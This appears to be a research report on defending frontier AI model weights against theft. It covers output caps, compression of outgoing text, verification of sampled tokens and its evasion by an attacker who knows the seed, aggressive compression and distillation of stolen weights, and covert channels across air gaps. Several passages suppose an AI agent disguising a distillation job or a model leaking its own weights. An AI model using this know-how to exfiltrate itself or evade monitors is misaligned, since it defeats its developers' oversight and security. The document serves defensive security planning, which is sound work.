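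Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The table shows how long it would take to steal a 1 TB model if all of a service's 1 TB of daily text compressed as well as the test data did.

| Method | Test data | Compression ratio | Minimum theft time | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Chatbot conversations | 0.18 | 5.6 days | No text is lost, but both ends must calculate identical probabilities |
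| Small model with an adapter for the topic | Chatbot conversations | 0.09 | 11 days | As above; an automatic chooser found the right topic 55% of the time |
| Short rewrite, then compression | Competition mathematics | 0.034 to 0.039 | 26 to 29 days | The customer loses the original wording |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and coding problems | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 270 days to 4.6 years | 28% to 93% of the small model's relevant errors remain |

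The ratios compare the compressed text with a version that already uses only about 17 bits per token. Ordinary text files use roughly twice that, so the savings would be larger if measured against them. The ratios apply almost directly to the traffic estimates based on two bytes (16 bits) per token.

The first two methods are lossless, so the customer gets exactly the text the large model wrote. The small model was Mistral-7B, and the conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An adapter trained on the right topic, such as code or roleplay, halved the compressed size on average. Choosing the adapter automatically from the prompt alone gave a compression ratio of 0.10, nearly as good as always using the right one, because adapters for other topics also helped. On WildChat, a second collection of conversations, the right adapter reduced the ratio from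 0.17 to 0.10.

Lossless compression seems the closest of these methods to practical use, although it requires extra computation for every answer. The same model can also produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and a small mismatch early in a message can make the rest impossible to decode.

In the third method, the large model rewrites its answer as briefly as it can before the small model compresses it. On competition mathematics, this reduced the compression ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, or to 0.034 when the system made ten rewrites and kept the most compressible. Choosing the most compressible rewrite instead of a random one changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The test did not measure clarity or teaching value, which some customers would care about more. Chatbot conversations may not shrink to 0.034, because the mathematical solutions were already easier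 to compress.

The fourth method works like the game Twenty Questions. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku tries a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The much stronger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The computer that runs Opus can also run a copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the boundary.

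The success rate was much less impressive than the compression. The method corrected Haiku's answers to between 7% and 72% of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, depending on the benchmark. The 72% comes from only 12 number theory problems, and Haiku corrected 67% of those by answering its own questions, without Opus's help. The best compression ratio, 0.0006, comes from the competition problems, where the method corrected only 7%. The ratio was low there because ten bits is a small fraction of Opus's long solutions. Opus also had the correct answers in these tests, which it would not have with a real customer.

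Even a modest failure rate removes most of the benefit of compression, because the company must send the failed answers some other way. Suppose nine answers in ten compress to 0.001 and the tenth needs lossless compression at 0.09. The average ratio is then about 0.01, which gives a minimum theft time of 100 days rather than 1,000. If only half the answers compress to 0.001, the minimum is 22 days.

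### Keeping the reasoning inside

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers can usually do without it. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, withholding the reasoning cuts the outgoing text to a tenth, so a theft that would have taken one day takes ten. A company that already withholds the reasoning has nothing more to gain. The estimate for Google may include some reasoning, in which case less text left its data centres than estimated.

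Thiergart and colleagues list this among several ways to save capacity. A company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or combine many results into a summary before sending them out. The most capable model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside could write the code and run it. This suits a research laboratory better than a public service, whose customers often want the full document or program.

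### Checking that the answers are genuine

An attacker who wants to steal the weights unnoticed has to disguise them as the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues proposed slowing this down by checking whether the model would really have produced those answers.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always give the same text. In the proposed system, a secure log records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server runs a trusted copy of the model and repeats the calculation for a random sample of the log. If a token in the logged answer differs from the recalculated one, the server that wrote the answer may have been hiding data in it.

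The difference may also be an innocent result of rounding. Computers add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on how busy they are, and the order slightly changes the rounded total. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. The verification server therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. If it would accept n different tokens at some point in the text, an attacker can convey at most log₂ n bits there without failing the check, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Adding up these limits over the whole text gives a limit on the hidden data, whatever method the attacker uses to hide it.

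The checks take fairly little compute. A model can process a finished text in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it token by token. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on two Llama and two Qwen models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who had to pass the check could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry data. For a service that outputs 1 TB of text a day, that is less than 5 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The leading commercial models are far larger than those tested. The test also used ordinary prompts,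 and the paper leaves open how much more data an attacker could send by searching for prompts on which the check is less effective.

It is unclear how often the check flags honest text. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1% of tokens, but its introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. The results appear only as graphs, which do not settle which figure is right. In a 500-token answer, a 1% rate would produce five false flags on average, while a 0.01% rate would produce one in about every 20 answers. Even at the lower rate, a service that checked all of its 1 TB of text would get some 50 million false flags a day.

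The company therefore needs a rule for when a flag should raise an alarm, which Rinberg and colleagues left to whoever runs the system. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed. The false alarms do not show which of the two published rates is correct, because even the lower one would produce at least five flags in a stream of that length.

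Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers instead. However long it runs, its chance of raising a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that honest traffic remains similar to the traffic used to calibrate it. In tests on four models, it never raised a false alarm and always caught the attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

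An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest output varied more. At 0.030 bits per token and two bytes of text per token, a service that outputs 1 TB of text a day would leak about 1.9 GB a day, and stealing a 1 TB model would take nearly a year and a half. The undetected leak is therefore consistent with the estimate of more than 200 days, although a smaller secret such as a password would leak almost immediately.

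Unlike the cap, the check does not create a physical floor. The 200 days hold only if the attacker cannot access the verification server or the log, influence the seeds, predict which answers the server will sample, or use another channel, such as the timing of the answers. An attacker who does not care about being caught can also ignore the check and send the weights as fast as the cap allows. The company could prevent that by holding back each answer until it passed, but it would then have to check all of them rather than a sample.

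Compression mainly slows this second kind of attacker. At a compression ratio of 0.09, stealing the 1 TB model openly takes at least 11 days instead of one. Compression does not lengthen the 200 days needed for a hidden theft, because customers receive as many tokens as before and each token can conceal as much data. A thief facing both defences could choose between about 11 days with a high risk of discovery and more than 200 days with a low risk.

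## How small a stolen model can be made

An outbound cap fixes how fast data can leave a facility, but not how much data a thief needs to take. For model weights, the required quantity is

Q = P × b

where P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits that store each one. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 6 TB at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training, and 1.5 TB at 4 bits. A thief can lower b by compressing the weights, or P by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. How far either can go depends partly on skill, so a more capable attacker may be able to shorten the delay without finding a faster link. This can cancel the benefit of compressing outgoing text, since a cap ten times lower gains nothing if the stolen file is also ten times smaller.

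### Why a thief can compress harder than an operator

Companies already compress their models, because smaller weights need less memory and chips can read them faster. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Storing weights at 4 bits each is now well established and 2 bits is maturing, according to *ShamAN-Q* (2026). Anyone can download *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter Chinese model compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight. Its weights take up roughly 875 GB, compared with 5.6 TB at 16 bits.

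Researchers disagree about how much lower-precision weights harm a model. Some report little or no loss at very low precision, while others find substantial losses below 6 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how they evaluated their models. Its experiments suggest that, for a fixed amount of memory, a larger model with low-precision weights is generally better than a smaller one with high-precision weights.

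An operator's compressed model has to answer customers quickly, so the chips must be able to use the weights more or less as stored. A thief has to unpack the file only once, and it hardly matters if that takes a week. The thief can also accept damage from compression that would drive customers away, because further training can repair some of it.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this freedom makes. Its method replaces short groups of weights with the closest entries in a small shared table, does the same with the remaining error, and later retrains the unpacked model. The method was tested on two small open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The table compares the results with those of AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run efficiently.

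| Model | Repair training | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | none (original) | 16 | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | none (original) | 16 | 70.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
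| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

In the most striking result, Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits took up about a fourteenth of its original file size and lost only 1.6 points after repair. The repair used only about 0.014% as many tokens as the model's original training, which used 7 trillion. If the same fraction were enough for GPT-4, whose training reportedly used $78 million of computing, the repair would cost about $11,000. Even a hundred times that would be a small price for a thief who could not afford to train such a model.

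Qwen2-7B did much worse, falling by more than nine points at 2.26 bits, and the new method was barely better than AQLM. Qwen2-7B had only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, which may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

MMLU scores may also understate the damage. At 1.15 bits, Qwen2-1.5B's average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69 nats (a logarithmic unit). This increase is more than half the gap between the original 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. A thief would probably care more about long, difficult tasks, which Brown and colleagues did not test, than about multiple-choice questions.

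They also report that Llama-3-70B, a larger model, kept a very low error in its weights when compressed to as little as 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original. They did not run the compressed model, so this test does not show what it could still do. Larger models also tend to have smaller individual weights, which would reduce the measured error unless the measurement corrected for it. The result is a reason to suspect that large models compress better than small ones, but it is weak evidence that a 0.1-bit copy would be worth stealing.

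### From bits to days

Brown and colleagues used a simple formula to estimate how long a hidden theft would take. They imagined an attacker who controls the server and many customer accounts, and hides pieces of the weights in the answers to those accounts. The number of days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits
- c is the compression ratio (1 if the thief does not compress the weights)
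- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day
- N is the number of accounts the attacker controls
- s is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data.

Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³. They assumed 100 million daily users, of whom the attacker controls 0.2%, or 200,000. Each receives ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), and a tenth of the output can carry hidden data. Without compression, this gives

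T = 2.88 × 10¹³ / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days

If the company has a constant chance p of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The table uses their value of 0.1% for p and their compression ratio of 1/32.

| Daily output per user | Time uncompressed | Time at 1/32 | Chance of success uncompressed | Chance of success at 1/32 |
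|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.25% | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Compression matters most when a service sends only text, because it makes an otherwise very unlikely theft likely to succeed. If the service also sends images, the thief would probably succeed even without compression.

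None of these times is a physical floor. The text service in the example sends out 3 TB a day, and the thief uses only 0.02% of that to stay hidden. If the cap were set at 3 TB a day, a thief who could fill it and did not mind discovery would need 29 hours to take the uncompressed model, or 54 minutes if it were compressed to 1/32 of its size.

The constant chance of detection is probably the weakest assumption. An attacker moving more data should be easier to notice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, and the 0.1% daily chance is a guess about how well an attacker can hide from a defender. If the daily chance were 1%, the 188-day theft would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own machines, which the company might notice.

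The 1/32 ratio is also optimistic for the thief, because it means 0.5 bits per parameter, lower than any level at which they tested a working model's exam score. At 1.15 bits, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time.

Their figure for hidden data comes from research on text, and they applied it to images, voice and video for simplicity. If checks like those of Rinberg and colleagues limited the thief to 0.5% of the text, the 188 days would become about ten years.

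A company can avoid the much shorter times for images and voice by generating them on separate servers. Then only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights, so the cap on those machines can stay low.

### Making weights harder to compress

A company could also try to make compression less effective. Correlated weights are easier to compress, so Brown and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B extra training that penalized correlations between them. This made the weights about 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the stolen file grew by the same proportion, a 188-day theft would take between 193 and 206 days.

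They also tested a defence that regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. They found a mathematical method that undid much of this and easily recovered the function of a single layer, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder. Their preferred defence was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy of the weights was made. It survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark may help investigators trace a stolen model, but it does not slow the theft.

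### Training a smaller copy before the theft

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much computing to train. An intruder could in principle distil a model inside the facility and take only the student.

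Suppose a teacher model with 3 trillion parameters, of which it uses only 100 billion for each token, is distilled into a student with 30 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Training the student takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running the teacher takes about two per active parameter per token, for a total of about 3.8 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 11,000 days, so a thousand of them would need about 11 days.

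Such a job would be conspicuous in most data centres, because GPUs are expensive, their owners usually have other work for them, and someone is likely to ask why a thousand are busy with an unknown training run. It might be less conspicuous in a research laboratory whose AI agents routinely start training runs of their own. An agent with permission to run experiments could also describe the job as an experiment.

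The student would take up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The table compares it with other copies of the same 3-trillion-parameter model under two caps on outbound data, 1 TB a day for a public service and 10 GB a day for a laboratory that sends out very little.

| Copy | Size | Minimum time at 1 TB a day | Minimum time at 10 GB a day | Evidence that it would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 6 TB | 6 days | 600 days | It is the original |
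| 4 bits per parameter | 1.5 TB | 36 hours | 150 days | Companies already run models this way |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 430 GB | 10 hours | 43 days | Exam scores for one very small model |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 38 GB | 54 minutes | 3.8 days | Error in the weights only |
| Distilled student | 15 GB | 11 days of training, then 22 minutes | 11 days of training, then 1.5 days | Distillation is common, but the student is usually weaker |

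Distillation isn't worth the time under the looser cap, because the 4-bit copy could be copied out in 36 hours, but under the tighter cap it cuts the minimum from 150 days to less than two weeks. A company with a tight cap therefore has a particular reason to monitor how its GPUs are used.

The company may already have distilled the model itself. Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard practice at leading laboratories, which use it to make cheaper models for their customers. A thief who found one of these on the same servers could take it without having to train anything. A cap that protects the largest model for months may protect the smaller one for only hours.

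### Whether larger models will help

A larger model takes longer to steal if the cap stays the same, but models have not grown steadily. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters in 2023, and many later models were smaller. Vladimir Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, attributes this mainly to the limited memory of the available servers, which in 2024 could run a model of only about 1.1 to 1.3 trillion parameters at an acceptable speed. Newer hardware holds far more, and Nesov estimates that the largest models will have about 10 trillion parameters in 2026 and 240 trillion in 2028.

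Open models, which anyone can download, have been getting larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) had 1 trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, and the company released the weights in July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Musk's closed model Grok 5, still unreleased in early December 2026, was first announced at 6 trillion parameters. It may turn out larger, because Musk's company has also been training a model with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

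*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they can state correctly. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion. Both estimates are rough, and the 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion.

A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that many leading models have fewer than the 10 trillion parameters Nesov estimated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Nesov's estimate for 2026 assumed 13 times as many operations. By the same method, 10²⁶ operations would suit a model of about 3 trillion parameters. Nesov replied, in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

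If a 240-trillion-parameter model did appear in 2028, a copy at 1.15 bits per parameter would be about 35 TB, or five weeks of output under a cap of 1 TB a day. But the company would probably be sending out more text by then, so the cap would have to be higher.

### Is there a smallest capable model?

Small models have quickly caught up with earlier large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming GPU matched the best models from 6 to 12 months before. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for instance, came out a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and had about a sixty-seventh of its reported parameters. It scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against GPT-4's 31%, and ranked slightly higher in users' votes. Epoch AI cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on popular tests.

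Open models in general have stayed close to the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025, as listed in *Open-weight models*, and at four months since January 2026. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months. These figures cover open models of any size, including very large ones such as Kimi K3, so they are weaker evidence about how small a capable model can be. The short lag does limit the value of a very slow theft, because a thief who needs a year may end up with a model no better than a free one.

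A small model that matches last year's best shows that the earlier model was much larger than its abilities required, although it is not a compressed copy of this year's best. Nobody knew how to build the small model at the time, but a far more capable attacker might work out how to build one that matches a current model.

The firmest lower limit on a model's size comes from facts it cannot work out from anything else, because each one has to take up some space in its weights. Li cites research estimating that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models were hardly better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month for models of a fixed size.

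If a 3-trillion-parameter model stored 2 bits of facts per parameter, a copy that kept all of them would take up at least 750 GB. Real models may store less, because few facts appear in the training data often enough for a model to learn them reliably. The good exam score at 1.15 bits is consistent with this limit, since a compressed model could lose many obscure facts without doing much worse on MMLU.

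This limit gives the defender little protection, however. Most of the facts in a model come from public text, and a thief can let the stolen copy look them up. The thief mainly needs the model's skills, and no one has established how few bits are needed to store them.

Theoretical work on quantization does not establish a minimum size for a stolen model. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the limit is 1.58 bits per weight, or three possible values. But *BTC-LLM* (2025), which lets groups of weights share a code, reports that models at 0.8 to 0.9 bits per weight matched its results at 1.11 bits. Even if a limit on bits per weight were correct, a thief could still shrink the model by using fewer weights.

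The minimum size also depends on how much computing the thief can afford afterwards. A 4-bit copy is ready to run, but a 1-bit copy needs some repair first. The thief could even take only the training method, which might fit in a few megabytes, and then pay for the whole training run.

A defender who expects a very capable attacker therefore cannot safely use the size of the weights file as Q. Planning for a 15 GB copy would be more cautious, though that figure is still a guess. Delaying its theft by 30 days would require a cap of 0.5 GB a day, slightly less than the estimated 0.7 GB of text that about 20 AI safety researchers receive from their models.

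## Air gaps and what still crosses them

The strictest cap on outbound data is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. Data may cross the gap only manually, under human control, according to the software company Shakudo's paraphrase of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary.

Governments have air-gapped their most sensitive networks for decades. The security company ESET (2021) also lists the systems that run pipelines, power grids and voting as air-gapped. The draft SL5 standard would extend the practice to AI companies.

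A system with no data link out of the building still needs supplies from outside, and people carry data in and out of it. The capacity C of an air gap is therefore the capacity of whatever they carry, plus whatever leaks through the walls. Because C is greater than zero, the delay Q/C is finite.

### What has to cross

Isolated computers need software updates, spare parts and eventually replacement, so people have to enter the building. Staff typically bring data in and take results out on removable drives. An AI laboratory would need more of these crossings than most organizations, because it trains models on large amounts of outside data and keeps buying new chips.

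The delay then depends on the timetable. Suppose staff bring in updates once a month and take out one drive of results every week. An outside thief has to get a program in with an update and get the stolen file out on the drives. The monthly delivery need not delay the thief, who can start the attack just before one, like a robber who arrives ten minutes before a time lock opens. If each drive holds an amount S, a drive leaves every P days and the thief can fill it, the theft takes at least

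T ≥ (n − 1) × P

where n is the number of drives needed, or Q/S rounded up.

A 1.5 TB copy of a model fills six 250 GB drives, so at one drive a week the theft takes at least 35 days from the first drive to the last. Using a single 2 TB drive reduces that minimum to zero. A technician who plugs in a drive during a repair and takes it home that evening would give the thief both crossings, in and out, in one visit.

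Drives hold so much data that carrying them across an air gap can transfer it faster than a slow cable. Moving one 1 TB drive a week averages about 13 megabits per second, 13 times the rate of a 1-megabit-per-second link. Stealing a 1 TB model over that link would take 93 days. A fingernail-sized memory card can also hold 1 TB. An employee could fill it in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second and carry it out in a pocket.

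Timetables are also less firm than cable speeds, because people make exceptions to them. If the cooling fails, a repair crew will come the same day, even if no visit is scheduled. An organization that wants to rely on the timetable therefore has to control unplanned crossings as strictly as planned ones.

For an AI company, even ordinary incoming text can be an attack. A model may follow instructions hidden in what it reads, or learn harmful behaviour from text that someone planted in its training data. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it. They also require people to review at least a sample of what the screening flags. According to their draft, the best available defences are still "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and better screening is an open research problem.

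### Which crossings attackers have used

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that targeted Iran's nuclear facilities. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* reports that operatives brought the worm in on a USB device, and that US and Israeli teams are believed to have written it. Sabotage only requires getting something in across the gap, so limiting outgoing data does not slow it.

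Another worm, Agent.btz, spread on removable drives through classified and unclassified US military networks. It got in through a laptop on US Central Command's network, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it, according to slides from the Black Hat security conference.

In 2021 ESET reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malware built for air-gapped networks, which spanned 15 years. All 17 were spying tools that used USB drives to move data across the gap, and at least one also carried out sabotage. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker sending data across by radio, sound or similar means, although people have alleged a few.

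About half of these programs could only send data out, so they collected only what their makers had told them to look for. The others could also receive commands, but each exchange had to wait for a drive to travel both ways. This delay protected the defender somewhat, because an attacker might need weeks to respond to anything unexpected inside. A program capable enough to make its own decisions would avoid most of that delay.

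The review is good evidence that USB drives are the usual way across an air gap, but weaker evidence that attackers rarely use other routes. It covers only malware that can communicate across the gap, so it would exclude an attack that arrived inside new hardware and never reported back. Security companies also learn of new malware largely from reports their products send them, and isolated machines send none. Several of the 17 operated for years before anyone exposed them.

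Attackers have also come in through suppliers. *PIXHELL Attack* (Guri, 2024) recounts a 2018 US Department of Homeland Security report that Russian hackers had reached the isolated systems of American electric utilities through outside vendors.

More recent cases still mostly involve USB drives. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) notes that in August 2023 the security company Kaspersky blamed APT31, a group with suspected links to China, for malware that spread to isolated networks on infected drives. In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had used USB drives to steal data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times (TechRadar, *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*).

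The simplest remedy is to remove the USB ports, which ESET calls the ultimate protection. Organizations that cannot do this can keep ports only on the machines that need them and clean every drive before bringing it in. Cleaning depends on recognizing the attack, so it works less well against a very capable attacker, who may exploit a flaw that defenders don't know about. Over ten years, Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in a single Windows feature that many of the 17 programs exploited.

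### Measured covert channels

A computer gives off heat, light, sound, radio waves and magnetic fields, and the current it draws from the mains varies with its workload. Software can influence all of these, so it can use them as covert channels, much as the evolved radio used its board's metal tracks as an aerial.

Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University has published many of the best-known demonstrations of data crossing air gaps. Guri's *RAMBO* tested radio, *PIXHELL Attack* tested sound from computers without loudspeakers, and *SmartAttack* (2025) tested ultrasound with a smartwatch as the receiver. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) built a channel from the power supply of USB ports and compiled the rates of earlier channels. The fastest channels use light, as in *LED-it-GO* (2017) and *LaserShark* (Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues, 2021).

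| Medium | Published rate | Distance | Needed besides a compromised computer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | A second computer beside it | Choi and colleagues; *LED-it-GO* |
| USB power | 0.2 to 1 bit per second | A charging cable, or line of sight | A charging phone, or a view of a USB device | Choi and colleagues |
| Magnetic field | Up to 5 bits per second | Close by | A phone with a magnetic sensor | Choi and colleagues |
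| Sound, no loudspeakers | 5 to 20 bits per second | About 2 m | A microphone, phone or laptop | Guri, *PIXHELL Attack* |
| Ultrasound | Up to 50 bits per second | About 6 m | A loudspeaker and a compromised smartwatch | Guri, *SmartAttack* |
| Mains current | 10 or 1,000 bits per second | Along the wiring | A sensor on the power line | Choi and colleagues |
| Radio | 1,000 bits per second | 3 m | A radio receiver | Guri, *RAMBO* |
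| Radio, slower | About 100 bits per second | 7 m | A radio receiver | Guri, *RAMBO* |
| Light from an indicator lamp | Up to 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | A camera or light sensor | *LED-it-GO* |
| Light, with a laser | 100,000 bits per second out, 18,200 in | 25 m | A laser and a clear view of a suitable device | Kühnapfel and colleagues |

All of these channels need malicious software on the protected computer, so an outside attacker must already have used one of the ordinary crossings. The USB channel also needs administrator rights. An AI model that tried to leak data from the computer it runs on would already be inside the air gap, but running on a computer does not by itself give a model control of it.

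The receiver usually has to be within a few metres, and the rate falls with distance. In the smartwatch tests, a laptop sent 5 bits per second over 9 m without errors. At 50 bits per second, an eighth of the bits were wrong at 6 m and the transmission failed at 8 m. The wearer's body could also block the signal. When Choi and colleagues tried to pick up their channel by radio, they placed the antenna directly against the USB cable.

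Some of the channels are also fairly easy to notice. The USB channel can set off charging notifications or interrupt a mouse, and the sound channel in *PIXHELL Attack* puts a visible pattern on the screen. Guri found that dimming the pattern made it harder to see but weakened the sound.

The rates are laboratory results for particular machines, and a more capable attacker might exceed them. Published rates can also differ widely for the same channel. For a radio channel called USBee, *LED-it-GO* lists 4,800 bits per second, while Choi and colleagues list 160 to 640. Defenders should probably allow for at least a tenfold error in such figures.

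### A terabyte and a kilobyte

At 1,000 bits per second, sending 1 TB takes about 254 years and sending 1 kilobyte takes 8 seconds. The table gives the times at four of the published rates.

| What the attacker sends | 1 bit per second (USB power) | 50 bits per second (ultrasound) | 1,000 bits per second (radio) | 100,000 bits per second (laser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4 minutes | 5 seconds | a quarter of a second | 3 milliseconds |
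| 1 kilobyte | 2.2 hours | 2.7 minutes | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 megabyte | 93 days | 44 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| 15 GB | 3,800 years | 76 years | 3.8 years | 14 days |
| 1 TB | 250,000 years | 5,100 years | 254 years | 2.5 years |

If nobody can carry out a drive, an air gap puts a high floor on the time needed to steal model weights, but the floor is very low for passwords, keys and short messages, some of which can do harm even if nothing is stolen.

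A thief who has an encrypted backup of the model needs only the key. Even the heat channel, at 8 bits per hour, would leak a 256-bit key in 32 hours. The key therefore needs separate protection, for example in a chip that uses it without exposing it to the rest of the computer.

The 254-year estimate may also be too long. The stolen copy may be much smaller than 1 TB, and the 15 GB student model from the previous section would take only two weeks by laser. An attacker might use many transmitters at once. Guri received signals from four screens simultaneously and notes that the total rate grows with the number of screens. A thousand computers sending 1,000 bits per second each would reach 1 megabit per second, enough to send 1 TB in 93 days or 15 GB in 33 hours.

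To steal 1 TB in 30 days through covert channels, an attacker would need about 3.1 megabits per second, which is 31 times the laser rate and 3,100 times the radio rate. That many transmitters would have to avoid interfering with one another, and each would need a receiver within about 3 m. An attacker who could place receivers throughout a data centre would probably find it easier to carry out a memory card. The low covert-channel rates leave a comfortable margin for the full weights, but a much smaller one for a small copy.

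### Shielding an AI data centre

Governments worried about leaking signals long before AI. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that cheap equipment could pick up a computer screen's radio emissions from tens of metres away and reconstruct the picture. The US government calls both this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. The original concern was accidental emissions, but shielding also weakens signals that malware sends on purpose.

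Thiergart and colleagues apply these defences to AI. Their draft places every machine on the isolated network inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling leave no gaps. Most of the requirements correspond to a type of covert channel:

- Radio shielding surrounds the zone, and the computers that process the weights sit in shielded racks as well.
- Windows are forbidden. Where safety codes require one, it must not open and must block radio and light.
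- The walls muffle sound, and equipment on the power supply prevents anyone from reading data in the current.
- No wireless devices, cameras or microphones may enter, so phones and smartwatches cannot act as receivers.

Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two of them must always be present. These rules address the risk of someone carrying out data on a memory card more directly than shielding does. Computers with access to the weights may run only software that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed, which makes it harder to run the malware that covert channels depend on.

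Shannon's formula gives a rough idea of how much shielding helps. In *RAMBO*, the radio signal 3 m from the computer was about 160 times stronger than the noise. At that ratio, a channel can carry at most log₂(1 + 160), or about 7.3, bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If shielding weakened the signal by a factor of a million, it would be about 6,000 times weaker than the noise, and the maximum would fall to 0.00023 bits per second per hertz, about 32,000 times lower.

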